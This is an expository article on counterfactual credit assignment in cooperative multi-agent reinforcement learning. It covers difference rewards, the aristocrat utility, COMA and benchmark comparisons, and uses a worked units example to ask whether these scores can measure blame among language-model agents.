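# Counterfactual credit assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning and its use for assigning blame

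## Shared reward, credit and blame in a team of agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a common environment. In the cooperative form, every agent receives the same number, the shared reward, which scores the team's outcome. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent, action or message contributed to that number. A counterfactual method does this by comparing what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Difference rewards, COMA and value decomposition are three well-known approaches to credit assignment, all designed to help agents learn.

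When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent was responsible. A credit assignment method that already produces one number per agent for training is an obvious candidate for finding out. Whether that number also measures blame depends on what the method assumes about how the agents' actions combine.

### The cooperative game

The usual model is a cooperative stochastic game, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) describe in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. At each step, the environment is in a state *s*, and each of *n* agents simultaneously picks an action *u*ᵢ. These actions form the joint action *u* = (*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on *s* and *u*, and all the agents receive the same reward *r*(*s*, *u*). The symbol *u*₋ᵢ stands for the actions of every agent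 except *i*.

An agent usually observes only part of the state and acts on its history *h*ᵢ, the record of what it has observed and done so far. Its policy πᵢ(*u*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) gives the probability of each action after each history. The textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) calls essentially the same model a Dec-POMDP, short for decentralized partially observable Markov decision process.

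Rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them, so agents learn from the return, which adds up all the rewards from time *t* onwards and discounts later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The value *V*(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* if all agents follow their policies. The action value *Q*(*s*, *u*) is the expected return if the team takes the joint action *u* now and follows its policies afterwards. The advantage is the difference, *A*(*s*, *u*) = *Q*(*s*, *u*) − *V*(*s*), which is positive when *u* is better than what the team does on average. A critic is a learned model that predicts such values. All of these quantities describe the team as a whole, so a credit assignment method is needed to separate out agent *i*'s contribution.

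Training can use information that the agents lack when they act. Deployed agents may have a narrow view and little or no means of communicating, but training often takes place in a simulator or laboratory, where the designer can record the full state *s* and all the agents' actions *u*. Only the policies are deployed, so a critic used just for training can take *s* and *u* as inputs. This arrangement is called centralized training for decentralized execution. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s, in which a planner solves the problem for the whole team and then gives each member part of the solution. He counts as central information anything unavailable during execution, including the other agents' policies.

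The alternative is to treat the team as one large agent, but then the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. Central training avoids this, but its critic uses the whole state, so it can give an action a low value because of information the agent could not have had. This matters when those values are used to assign blame.

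### Why agents learn slowly from a shared reward

A policy-gradient method trains a policy by making an action more probable after a high return and less probable after a low one. With a shared reward, the return after agent *i*'s action also depends on the actions of all the other agents, which are also exploring. A good action can therefore become less probable because a teammate made a mistake at the same time. Foerster and colleagues describe the resulting learning signal as very noisy, particularly in large teams.

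Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, put a size on the noise. They approximate the variance of one agent's gradient estimate as

Var(*g*ᵢ) ≈ σ²(own exploration) + (*n* − 1) · σ²(others' exploration).

The second term soon dominates. Yang and Liu measured it in a one-step congestion game, in which each of *n* agents places one unit of demand on one of *n* resources and all bear the same congestion cost. The variance rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. To keep the error constant, a designer must collect more runs per update as the team grows. Yang and Liu also argue that the established credit methods do not prevent this growth, because they extract each agent's signal from the same shared return. Their remedy needs a mathematical model of how the system should run. Engineers have such models for power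 grids and data centres, but for few other teams of agents.

Variance is only part of the problem. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game in which each agent has two actions. In this game, adding agents lowers the variance of the gradient but exponentially reduces the probability of a learning step in the right direction.

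A shared reward can also produce idle agents. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe a two-player soccer team that learns from the number of goals. Once one player becomes the better scorer, shots by the weaker player turn out worse on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem. They saw it when they trained two agents as a single centralized learner, and one agent worked while the other did very little.

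The other route is free-riding. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that badly behaving agents collect positive rewards whenever their teammates behave well. Free-riding also occurs among language models. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists as a known failure a sub-agent that contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit, and *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents a persistent challenge in both classical and language-model training.

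An individual reward can work worse than a shared one. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) reports an experiment in a cooking game where only one of the chefs can supply ingredients. When the chefs shared the credit for intermediate steps, they learned to cooperate. When the experimenters instead gave the same total to whichever chef performed the step, the team's return collapsed to 0.4, and in one version of the test the number of usable ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The supplier had stopped supplying ingredients. Its work made the other chef's step possible, but the new rule rewarded only the chef who performed that step.

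### Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a prompt, writes a response, and may call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, whose results go into its next prompt. A team consists of several such agents that have different roles and exchange messages. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained such a team in *Avalon-M1*. One agent, the CEO, draws up a plan and hires up to eight specialists, who have titles such as "Data Engineer" and report to it. The agents share a file system, post to message-board channels and message one another directly. All of them run on the same model, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. Each run produces a trace, which records the messages, tool calls and results in order. The shared reward is the single outcome at the end of the run, such as the share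 of tests that the finished program passes.

The cooperative game fits such a team fairly well. In the version Amato presents, an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is the complete response it writes, and the length of the game is the maximum number of turns in the conversation. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also treats a whole message as one decision, so each run in its experiments has only 2 to 10 decisions.

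These agents, however, often take turns, so a later agent reads what an earlier one wrote, and a poor message can ruin all the work that follows. Nobody can list all the messages an agent might have written instead, so one can only sample some of them. For teams that act in a fixed order, *COSAC* (2026) notes that a single total reward does not determine each agent's share.

Some developers avoid dividing credit among the agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, the makers of the Kimi K2.5 model trained only the agent that directs the others and froze the rest, partly because credit was ambiguous. Zarov and colleagues trained every agent and gave the same advantage to every token the agents wrote. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. *s³* (2026), a method for training swarms of agents, is similar. Eight independent teams attempt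 the same problem, and each team's advantage is its reward minus the mean of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation. Training makes the habits that distinguish successful teams more likely and those that distinguish failed teams less likely, while the effects of habits they share cancel out.

So a team can learn without any individual credit, but Zarov and colleagues needed large batches to achieve this. They doubt that the method alone will work for hundreds of agents, and accept that it may overestimate or underestimate particular agents' contributions. Such errors can average out over many runs, but within one failed run the method gives careful and careless specialists the same negative score.

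### Learning, diagnosis and blame

People want a number per agent for at least three reasons, and the reasons place different demands on it.

A training signal is used to change a policy, so it can be badly wrong in any single run as long as the errors cancel over thousands of runs. It can also leave out anything that is the same for all of an agent's available actions, because learning depends only on how those actions compare. For example, adding 5 to the score of every action an agent could have taken does not change which one it should prefer, but it would make that agent look better than its teammates.

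Diagnosing a failed run helps developers decide what to change before the next one. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model teams, defines failure attribution as a procedure that takes the system's configuration, the user's request and the trace of a failed run, and returns the responsible agent and the step at which the failure entered. Qi, Ma and colleagues value it chiefly as a guide to repair, but the simplest repair may be to add a checking step or to change an agent that made no mistake. Amato cites a 2025 analysis of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building such teams. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, and the largest share of failures came from how the developers had organized the system rather than from the underlying models, so these failures may not be any agent's fault.

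Blame concerns a run that is already over. A blame score is a number for each agent or step, meant to express how much of the failure it accounts for. The score must be accurate for that particular run, not just on average across runs, and it must be comparable between agents. Qi and colleagues' definition combines blame with diagnosis, because it names a responsible agent in order to guide repair. They also observe that most current attribution methods assume a single cause with a single effect, although real failures often have several interacting causes. Even a very small team can fail in this way.

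### The units example

Two agents process a document that contains a length. The Extractor converts the length to either metric or imperial units and passes on only the number, without the unit. The Calculator assumes one of the two systems and computes a result. The team scores 1 if the units match and 0 if they do not. The Extractor uses metric 90% of the time, and the Calculator assumes metric 80% of the time. The two choices are independent because the number has no label.

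| | Calculator assumes metric (80%) | Calculator assumes imperial (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Extractor writes metric (90%)** | 1 (72% of runs) | 0 (18% of runs) |
| **Extractor writes imperial (10%)** | 0 (8% of runs) | 1 (2% of runs) |

In the notation of the cooperative game, *u*₁ is the unit that the Extractor writes and *u*₂ is the unit that the Calculator assumes. The game lasts one step, so the action value *Q*(*s*, *u*) is the entry in the table. The value *V*(*s*) is the average score, 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

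Even here, each agent's exploration adds noise to the other's learning signal. Metric is the better choice for the Extractor, since the team succeeds 80% of the time with metric and only 20% with imperial. But when the Extractor writes metric, the team still fails 20% of the time because of the other agent's choice, which the Extractor could neither observe nor influence.

In the failed run, the Extractor wrote metric and the Calculator assumed imperial. The advantage of that joint action is 0 − 0.74 = −0.74, and a method that relies on the shared reward alone assigns this figure to both agents. A developer could prevent a repetition by making the Extractor write the unit beside the number, or by making the Calculator reject any number without a unit. Since either change would work, knowing how to fix the failure doesn't establish who was at fault. The scores in the table don't establish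 it either, because they would be the same if the agents' names were swapped. The agents' habits do differ, since the Extractor writes metric nine times in ten and the Calculator assumes imperial only twice in ten. The remaining questions are whether that difference should count and how much of the failure belongs to each agent.

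## Difference rewards: comparing the outcome with one agent's action replaced

In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center studied how to reward large numbers of learning agents that have little or no central control. Their examples included satellite constellations, power grids and communication networks. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) start from a world utility *G*, which scores the behaviour of the whole system. Each agent learns to raise a private utility *g*ᵢ. The designer, who lacks a detailed model of the system, has to choose private utilities that lead to a high *G*.

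Wolpert and Tumer's best-known proposal for the private utility is the difference reward. In the cooperative game, this is the shared reward *G* minus what *G* would have been if one agent's action had been replaced by a default action.

### Two requirements for a private reward

Wolpert and Tumer's first requirement is that whatever helps the agent must also help the team. Choosing private rewards that add up to *G* does not guarantee this. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* gives the example of six drivers travelling between two towns. Three drivers take each of two routes, and every journey costs 83 units. Then a short, low-cost road opens that links the two routes. Each driver again looks for the lowest-cost route, and the six end up spread over three routes at a cost of 92 units each. None of them can do better by switching alone. The total cost is the sum of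 the drivers' costs, but each driver ignores the congestion he causes for the others.

They therefore call a system factored if, whenever only one agent changes what it does, that agent's private utility rises exactly when *G* rises. The shared reward meets this requirement trivially, since *g*ᵢ = *G*.

The second requirement, learnability, is that an agent's reward should depend mostly on its own move. Wolpert and Tumer measure it as the ratio of how much the reward changes when the agent changes its move (the signal) to how much it changes when the other agents change theirs (the noise). The shared reward has low learnability, which falls further as the team grows. A reward that depended only on the agent's own move would have no noise, but Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that such a reward is not in general factored. They look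 instead for the most learnable factored reward.

### Why the difference reward is aligned with the team's

Write *c*ᵢ for agent *i*'s default action. The difference reward is

*D*ᵢ(*u*) = *G*(*u*ᵢ, *u*₋ᵢ) − *G*(*c*ᵢ, *u*₋ᵢ).

Now suppose that agent *i* switches from *u*ᵢ to another action *u*′ᵢ while the others keep their actions. The second term is the same before and after, so it cancels:

*D*ᵢ(*u*′ᵢ, *u*₋ᵢ) − *D*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ, *u*₋ᵢ) = *G*(*u*′ᵢ, *u*₋ᵢ) − *G*(*u*ᵢ, *u*₋ᵢ).

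Any change that raises the agent's reward therefore raises the team's reward by the same amount. This holds for any default action and any *G*, whether additive or full of interaction terms.

Additivity affects how much noise the other agents add to agent *i*'s reward. If *G* is a sum of separate terms *f*ⱼ(*u*ⱼ), one for each agent, then *D*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ) − *f*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ), which does not depend on what the other agents did. If *G* has interaction terms, the subtraction removes only the part of *G* that agent *i* cannot influence, so agent *i*'s reward still varies with its teammates' actions.

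The guarantee holds only when one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs. In the failed run of the units example, either agent could have raised its difference reward by switching units, but if both had switched, their units would still not have matched.

The proof also requires the subtracted term to stay the same whatever agent *i* does. This always holds in a one-step game. In a longer game, the other agents react to what agent *i* did, so their later actions in the record partly reflect its choice. Wolpert and Tumer therefore define an effect set, which contains all later states, of any agent, that agent *i*'s action influences. They replace the whole set with fixed values and leave the rest of the record unchanged.

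The result may be a history that could never have occurred, and Wolpert and Tumer call the operation "purely 'fictional'". They regard this as a strength, because one can compute the score from the record and *G* without working out how the system would have evolved. The operation suits training because the reward stays aligned with *G*. It is awkward for blame, because people who ask what would have happened without an agent's mistake usually want a possible history. Effect sets are also hard to identify. In their routing experiments, Wolpert and Tumer used an estimate of these sets that they called rather poor. They still beat the standard method, in which each router sends its traffic along the lowest-cost path for that traffic. The standard method's costs per packet were up to 32% higher.

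### The wonderful life and aristocrat utilities

Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. They called replacing the agent's action "clamping". In their early work they clamped the action to a vector of zeros, which in many problems amounts to removing the agent from the system.

One can also subtract an average in place of a single alternative. The aristocrat utility is

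*AU*ᵢ(*u*) = *G*(*u*) − Σₐ *p*ᵢ(*a*) *G*(*a*, *u*₋ᵢ),

where *a* runs over the actions open to agent *i* and *p*ᵢ(*a*) is the probability that it takes each one. An action scores above zero if it did better than the agent's average would have done against the same teammates. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action taken, so the alignment proof goes through as before. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, this is the most learnable of all the rewards that subtract something independent of the agent's action. They tested it on a problem in which each agent controls one faulty measuring device and decides whether to include it, the aim being a set of devices whose errors cancel out. Agents that learned from the aristocrat utility did best, and with 1,000 devices the gap between them and a simple search was as large as a factor of twenty.

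The average depends on the agent's own behaviour, which creates a circularity that Wolpert and Tumer described in 2001 in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. The designer needs the current probabilities of the agent's actions to compute the average, but the agent changes those probabilities as it learns from the new reward. The reward is then no longer the aristocrat utility for the agent's current behaviour. COMA avoids this problem because its average has no effect on the expected policy gradient. Wolpert and Tumer avoided it by going back to a fixed default, chosen to be close to the agent's average action.

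### The bar experiment

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the wonderful life utility on a version of W. Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem (1994). Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with *x* visitors earns the team a reward proportional to *x*e^(−*x*/6), which is highest when six people come, because the bar is dull with fewer and crowded with more. Six people on each of the seven nights would be only 42, a quarter of the agents.

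The agents learned in a very simple way. Each kept an estimate of the reward for every night, and after each week it moved the estimate for the night it had attended towards the reward it had just received. It then picked its next night at random, favouring nights with high estimates, and this preference grew stronger over time. Wolpert and colleagues kept the learning rule fixed and compared three rewards:

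- the team's total reward for the week, given to every agent
- an equal share of the reward for the night the agent attended ("uniform division")
- the wonderful life reward, which is the team's total minus what it would have been without that agent

They ran two versions of the experiment, one in which all seven nights counted equally and one in which only one night counted. The results are averages over 50 runs, except for the last column, which gives a typical example.

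| Reward | Weeks to reach the optimum, one night counts | Weeks to reach the optimum, all nights count | Team reward in week 2,000, all nights count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform division | never | never | 3.25 |
| Team total | 1,250 | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| Wonderful life | about 250 | just over 200 | 13.05 |

Uniform division fails even though the shares add up to the team's total. Suppose nine agents are at the bar and a tenth arrives. The night's reward falls from 2.01 to 1.89, but the tenth agent still collects a share of 0.19, so it learns to come back. Its wonderful life reward would instead be 1.89 − 2.01 = −0.12, and it would learn to stay away. With uniform division, the agents spread evenly over the week, about 24 to a night, and overcrowded the bar every night.

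Agents rewarded with the team total eventually reached the optimum, but noise from the other 167 agents slowed their learning. Their performance at week 2,000 also fell as Wolpert and colleagues added agents. The number of agents hardly affected performance under the wonderful life reward. That reward was also easier to supply, since each agent needed only the attendance on its own night.

In the best solution the agents found, six agents went on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all went on the seventh. Each of those 132 has a wonderful life reward of almost exactly zero, because without it there would still be 131 agents in the bar. Together, however, they lose the team nearly all the reward it could have earned on the seventh night. This does not harm learning, since no single agent could improve the outcome by switching nights. But if the reward were used as a blame score, it would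 assign almost no blame to any one of the 132.

### The cost of the counterfactual

The run gives the team's actual reward, but *G*(*c*ᵢ, *u*₋ᵢ) is the reward for a situation that never happened. In the bar problem, a formula gives this value. Most problems have no such formula, and the direct approach is to run a simulator once more for each agent, as Tumer and Adrian Agogino did for air traffic in 2007. A team of ten agents then needs eleven simulations for every step, and the simulator must be able to return to exactly the same state.

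Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator that can replay a step with one agent's action removed. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. Because fire spreads partly by chance, a second run could differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the agent. The simulator therefore saves the state of the random number generator and replays the step with the same random events but without that agent's firefighting. The difference in burning between the two versions is the agent's reward. Agents trained this way ended with a burn score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for agents trained on the shared reward, and they did better in all eight pairs of runs.

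Researchers have also tried to avoid the extra simulations. Moghaddasi reports that in 2015 Mitchell Colby and colleagues had each agent learn its own estimate of the team's score and used it to fill in the missing outcome. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes this estimate as local, meaning that it depends on the state and the agent's own action but not on the other agents' actions. A local estimate cannot represent an interaction term, so in the units example it would have to give "metric" the same value whatever the Calculator assumed.

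A critic that takes every agent's action as input can represent interactions, but its estimates may still be poor. Moghaddasi trained four COMA-style critics and compared their credit with the results of replaying each action to the end of the episode. The critics predicted the team's return well, explaining about 90% of its variation, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Credit is a difference between two predictions, and it can be much smaller than the error in either one. The training data also show, at each moment, only the outcome of the action the agent took, not the outcomes of the 19 others it could have taken. Agents trained with credit from such a critic did no better than agents trained with the shared reward.

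Replay also has limits. For one critic, Moghaddasi replayed each action 256 times, and the results were still too noisy to rank the agent's 20 actions. Replaying a single step takes little computation and gives precise results, but it misses everything that happens later. Judging a decision by its final consequences in an environment this random may take hundreds of runs for each alternative.

### Choosing the default action

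Every default gives an aligned reward, so designers have usually chosen one for convenience or faster learning. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* says the choice "can be problematic". In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer found that clamping an agent to something near its average action almost always led to a much better *G* than removing the agent. With three possible actions, the average is a third of each, which no agent could actually do.

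The default that replaces an agent's action can be arbitrary. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, describes an experiment in which each of 100 agents chooses three of four formats for its music system, and its satisfaction depends partly on whether its neighbours choose the same ones. The program recorded each choice by the format left out, so setting the record to zero meant that no format was left out and the default agent owned all four. The paper compared this with a default agent that owned none, which is close to the Groves mechanism, a standard rule in economics. Both rewards are aligned with the team's, and neither default is a choice the agents could make. The version with all four formats outperformed the other by more than two orders of magnitude.

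In Moghaddasi's simulator, the default action is to apply no water and clear no ground. Firefighting can never increase the burning, so an agent's difference reward for a step is never negative. A crew that treats useless cells or duplicates a teammate's work gets zero. If the default were instead the best action available to the crew, its difference reward could never be above zero. The replay also keeps every agent's position fixed. Aircraft may not drop water next to ground units, so a crew can block a drop by standing in the wrong place, but its difference reward for that step does not include the effect.

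When the agents are language models, the counterfactual usually leaves out the agent's message entirely. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains a pair in which a Thinker writes an analysis and a Solver uses it to answer a question. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward when the Solver answers without seeing the analysis. The Solver's solo answer doesn't depend on anything the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its reward doesn't bias the training signal.

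Removing an agent's output can give a misleading difference reward when the other agents are not used to working without it. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), three agents each describe one region of a chest X-ray, and a fourth combines their descriptions into a report. When the experimenters rewarded each regional agent by the drop in quality after deleting its description, the reports were slightly worse than with a shared reward, scoring 0.518 instead of 0.556 on one measure of clinical accuracy. The suggested reason is that the fourth agent never works with a missing description in normal use. The difference then depends partly on how well that agent handles an unfamiliar input, which the regional agent does not control.

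In July 2026, Huang's *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* proposed SAFE, a method that replaces the designer's hand-picked default action with one drawn at random from the agent's own past actions. Huang objects that a hand-picked default requires detailed knowledge of the task and has to be chosen again for every new one. In SAFE, a critic estimates what the team would have achieved with the default action. As the agent learns, its record fills with the actions it now prefers, so the default shifts toward them.

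Huang tested SAFE on simulated cars that drive close together and have to steer around oncoming vehicles. With three cars and two obstacles, 6.7% of SAFE's runs ended in a collision, compared with 76% to almost 100% for five established methods. Much of that gap probably comes from the controls, because several of those methods could choose only among five coarse manoeuvres while SAFE set the steering angle directly. A fairer comparison is with variants that also steered freely, including one whose default action was always to drive straight, and SAFE outperformed those too. During training, two of the cars learned to steer left around the obstacles and the third learned to drive straight. By the end, each car's usual default action was the manoeuvre it had learned.

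A default based on habit is useful for learning because it shows whether an action improves on the agent's current behaviour. But it is a lenient standard for blame, because an agent that has always made the same mistake will usually be compared with that mistake and score about zero.

### The units example

In the failed run, the Extractor wrote metric, the Calculator assumed imperial, and the team scored 0. To find the Extractor's difference reward, we keep the Calculator's assumption fixed and replace what the Extractor wrote. The last column of the table gives the score the Extractor would have received if it had written imperial.

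| Extractor's default action | Team's reward with the default | *D* for writing metric (what it did) | *D* for writing imperial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write imperial | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Write metric | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Write nothing | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

In every row, imperial scores one point more than metric, so a learning agent would learn to prefer imperial whichever of the three defaults is used, as the alignment proof guarantees. But a developer who reads the third column as blame would assign the Extractor the whole failure when the default is imperial, and none of it under either of the other defaults.

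The Calculator's score also depends on its default. It is −1 if the default is to assume metric and 0 if the default is to assume imperial. By choosing the two defaults, a developer can blame the failure on either agent, both or neither, and the two scores need not add up to the team's loss.

Each default corresponds to a view of what the Extractor should have done. Using imperial as the default holds it responsible for not matching an assumption it could not see. Using metric treats its normal practice, which usually succeeds, as acceptable. Using silence tests only whether the team would have been better off without the Extractor's message, and it would not have been, because the Calculator needs a number to compute anything. A developer might reasonably prefer a fourth default, in which the Extractor writes the unit beside the number. If the Calculator would have read and used the label,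 the team would have scored 1, and the Extractor again gets −1, this time for leaving out information it had.

The same issue arises in defining harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures the harm an action does by how much better off the user would have been under a default action, which has to be chosen separately. The default action in a difference reward is also a standard of conduct, and neither the formula nor the proof of alignment specifies it. Someone has to decide what the Extractor should have done before *D* can measure how much the team lost because the Extractor didn't do it.

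## COMA: comparing an action with the agent's own average

In 2017, Foerster and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA). The method compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of all the actions it could have taken, weighted by their probabilities under its current policy. A critic that learns from the team's experience estimates these values. A difference reward needs a default action and usually a simulator, but COMA needs neither. Its formula is the same as Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility, except that the critic's predictions replace the true team reward.

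### How the algorithm works

Each agent has an actor, the network that holds its policy πᵢ(*u*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ). During training, the agents share a single critic *Q*(*s*, *u*), which takes the full state and every agent's action as input.

The agents first play some episodes with their current policies. The trainer then adjusts the critic so that its predictions move towards the rewards that actually followed, combined with the critic's own predictions for later steps. Next, for each agent at each step, the trainer computes an advantage:

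*A*ᵢ(*s*, *u*) = *Q*(*s*, *u*) − Σₐ πᵢ(*a* | *h*ᵢ) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *u*₋ᵢ)

Here *a* runs over the actions open to agent *i*, while the other agents' actions *u*₋ᵢ stay as they were. The subtracted sum is the counterfactual baseline, the value the critic would expect if agent *i* alone drew its action again. Finally, each actor changes its parameters θ in the direction

*A*ᵢ(*s*, *u*) ∇ log πᵢ(*u*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ),

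as in other policy-gradient methods. The advantages differ between agents because each agent has its own baseline.

The baseline requires a value for every action the agent could have taken. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs all these values in a single pass, one for each of the agent's possible actions. This avoids having one output for each joint action, which would make the network impractically large. The trainer can then compute the baseline as a weighted average of the values.

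### Why the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged

Subtracting something from an agent's score could in principle change what the agent learns. Foerster and colleagues prove that this subtraction does not, at least on average. Call the baseline *b*. It depends on the state and the other agents' actions but not on the action that agent *i* took, so for a given state and given teammates' actions it is a constant. Its average contribution to the update is

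Σₐ πᵢ(*a*) *b* ∇ log πᵢ(*a*) = *b* Σₐ ∇πᵢ(*a*) = *b* ∇ Σₐ πᵢ(*a*) = *b* ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity π ∇ log π = ∇π. The last two steps hold because an agent's action probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are.

In the units example, suppose the Extractor has a single parameter θ, the log-odds of writing metric. It currently writes metric 90% of the time, so the slope of log π with respect to θ is +0.1 when it writes metric and −0.9 when it writes imperial. Each update to θ is the score times this slope.

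| Extractor, Calculator | Share of runs | Update from the team's score alone | Update from COMA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric, metric | 72% | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Metric, imperial | 18% | 0 | −0.01 |
| Imperial, metric | 8% | 0 | +0.81 |
| Imperial, imperial | 2% | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| **Average** | | **+0.054** | **+0.054** |

The individual updates look nothing alike, but both columns push the Extractor towards metric by the same amount on average.

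COMA also avoids the circularity of the aristocrat utility. Its average changes as the agent learns, but the average's expected contribution to the policy gradient is zero whatever the policy is, so the trainer can recompute it with the current probabilities before every update. Foerster and colleagues conclude that COMA converges to a locally optimal joint policy under the standard assumptions for actor-critic methods, including that the policies change much more slowly than the critic.

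### The StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the computer game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. The game cannot return to an exact earlier state, which rules out computing difference rewards by replay. The four maps had teams of three marines, five marines, five wraiths (a flying unit), and a mix of two dragoons and three zealots. Each team fought an identical team controlled by the game's built-in AI. The shared reward was the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus bonuses for kills and for winning.

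The COMA experiments also made the game harder by limiting each agent's view to the firing range of its weapon. On the five-marine map, a simple hand-written rule of advancing and concentrating fire won 98% of battles with a full view and 66% with the restricted view.

The experiments compared COMA with simplified versions of itself. Two of them gave each agent a critic that used only the information available to that agent. "Central *V*" had a critic that estimated the value of the full state without taking the actions as input. "Central *Q* and *V*" had a critic like COMA's but subtracted the team's average value *V*(*s*) instead of the counterfactual baseline. The table gives the average percentage of battles won.

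| Map | Hand-written rule | Own critic, *V* | Own critic, *Q* | Central *V* | Central *Q* and *V* | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

Most of the improvement over independent critics came from giving the critic the whole state. The last two columns show the effect of the counterfactual baseline alone, which added 4 to 10 points. On the mixed map, COMA averaged well below the hand-written rule, although its best training run reached 65%.

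Training was also steadier than with central *V*. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to COMA's gradient, which shrinks to zero as an agent settles on one action. The same property is a problem when the advantage is used to measure blame.

### Later benchmarks

Amato calls COMA very influential but says it is no longer widely used because newer methods tend to outperform it. Researchers now usually compare new methods with QMIX, a value decomposition method, and MAPPO, which gives every agent the ordinary team advantage and limits how far a single update can change a policy. *SMACv2* (2022), a harder version of the StarCraft tests, used both as baselines.

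*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks and found COMA among the weakest on most of them. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) compared eleven algorithms in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and reached the same conclusion. The table shows some of the returns, where higher is better.

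| Task | Benchmark | COMA | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four robots deliver shelves in a warehouse | 2020 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 49.4 |
| Three agents collect food | 2020 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| StarCraft, three stalkers and five zealots | 2020 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 20.4 |
| Four agents unlock rooms by standing on plates | 2025 | −4,392 | −211 | −136 |
| Pistons move a ball | 2025 | 678 | 992 | 991 |
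| Four agents spread out over four landmarks | 2025 | −1,177 | −1,278 | −971 |

In the 2020 benchmark, COMA kept up with the other algorithms on only one StarCraft task, the same task the experimenters had used to tune every algorithm's settings. In the 2025 benchmark, COMA ran with default settings.

Zhao and Xie (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They put all the methods into MAPPO's training procedure and, with few exceptions, changed only the formula for the advantage. On eleven StarCraft tasks, agents trained with COMA's formula won between 0% and 7% of battles, those with MAPPO's won between 40% and 99.5%, and those with a version that used QMIX's way of combining values won between 22% and 97.5%. MAPPO's team advantage, which gives every agent the same number, therefore did far better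 than COMA's individual advantage, reversing the result from 2017.

COMA's comparison was still useful when combined with others. Zhao and Xie's method mixes three baselines, which redraw the action of one agent, of a group of closely related agents, or of the whole team. Removing the one-agent baseline lowered the win rate from 87% to 78% on one map and from 76% to 62% on another.

At least one result goes against the general trend. In one comparison in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), where the agents' interests partly conflict, COMA averages 69,613, QMIX 68,427 and MAPPO 37,480. The standard deviations are all about 45,000, so this is weak evidence that COMA is better even there.

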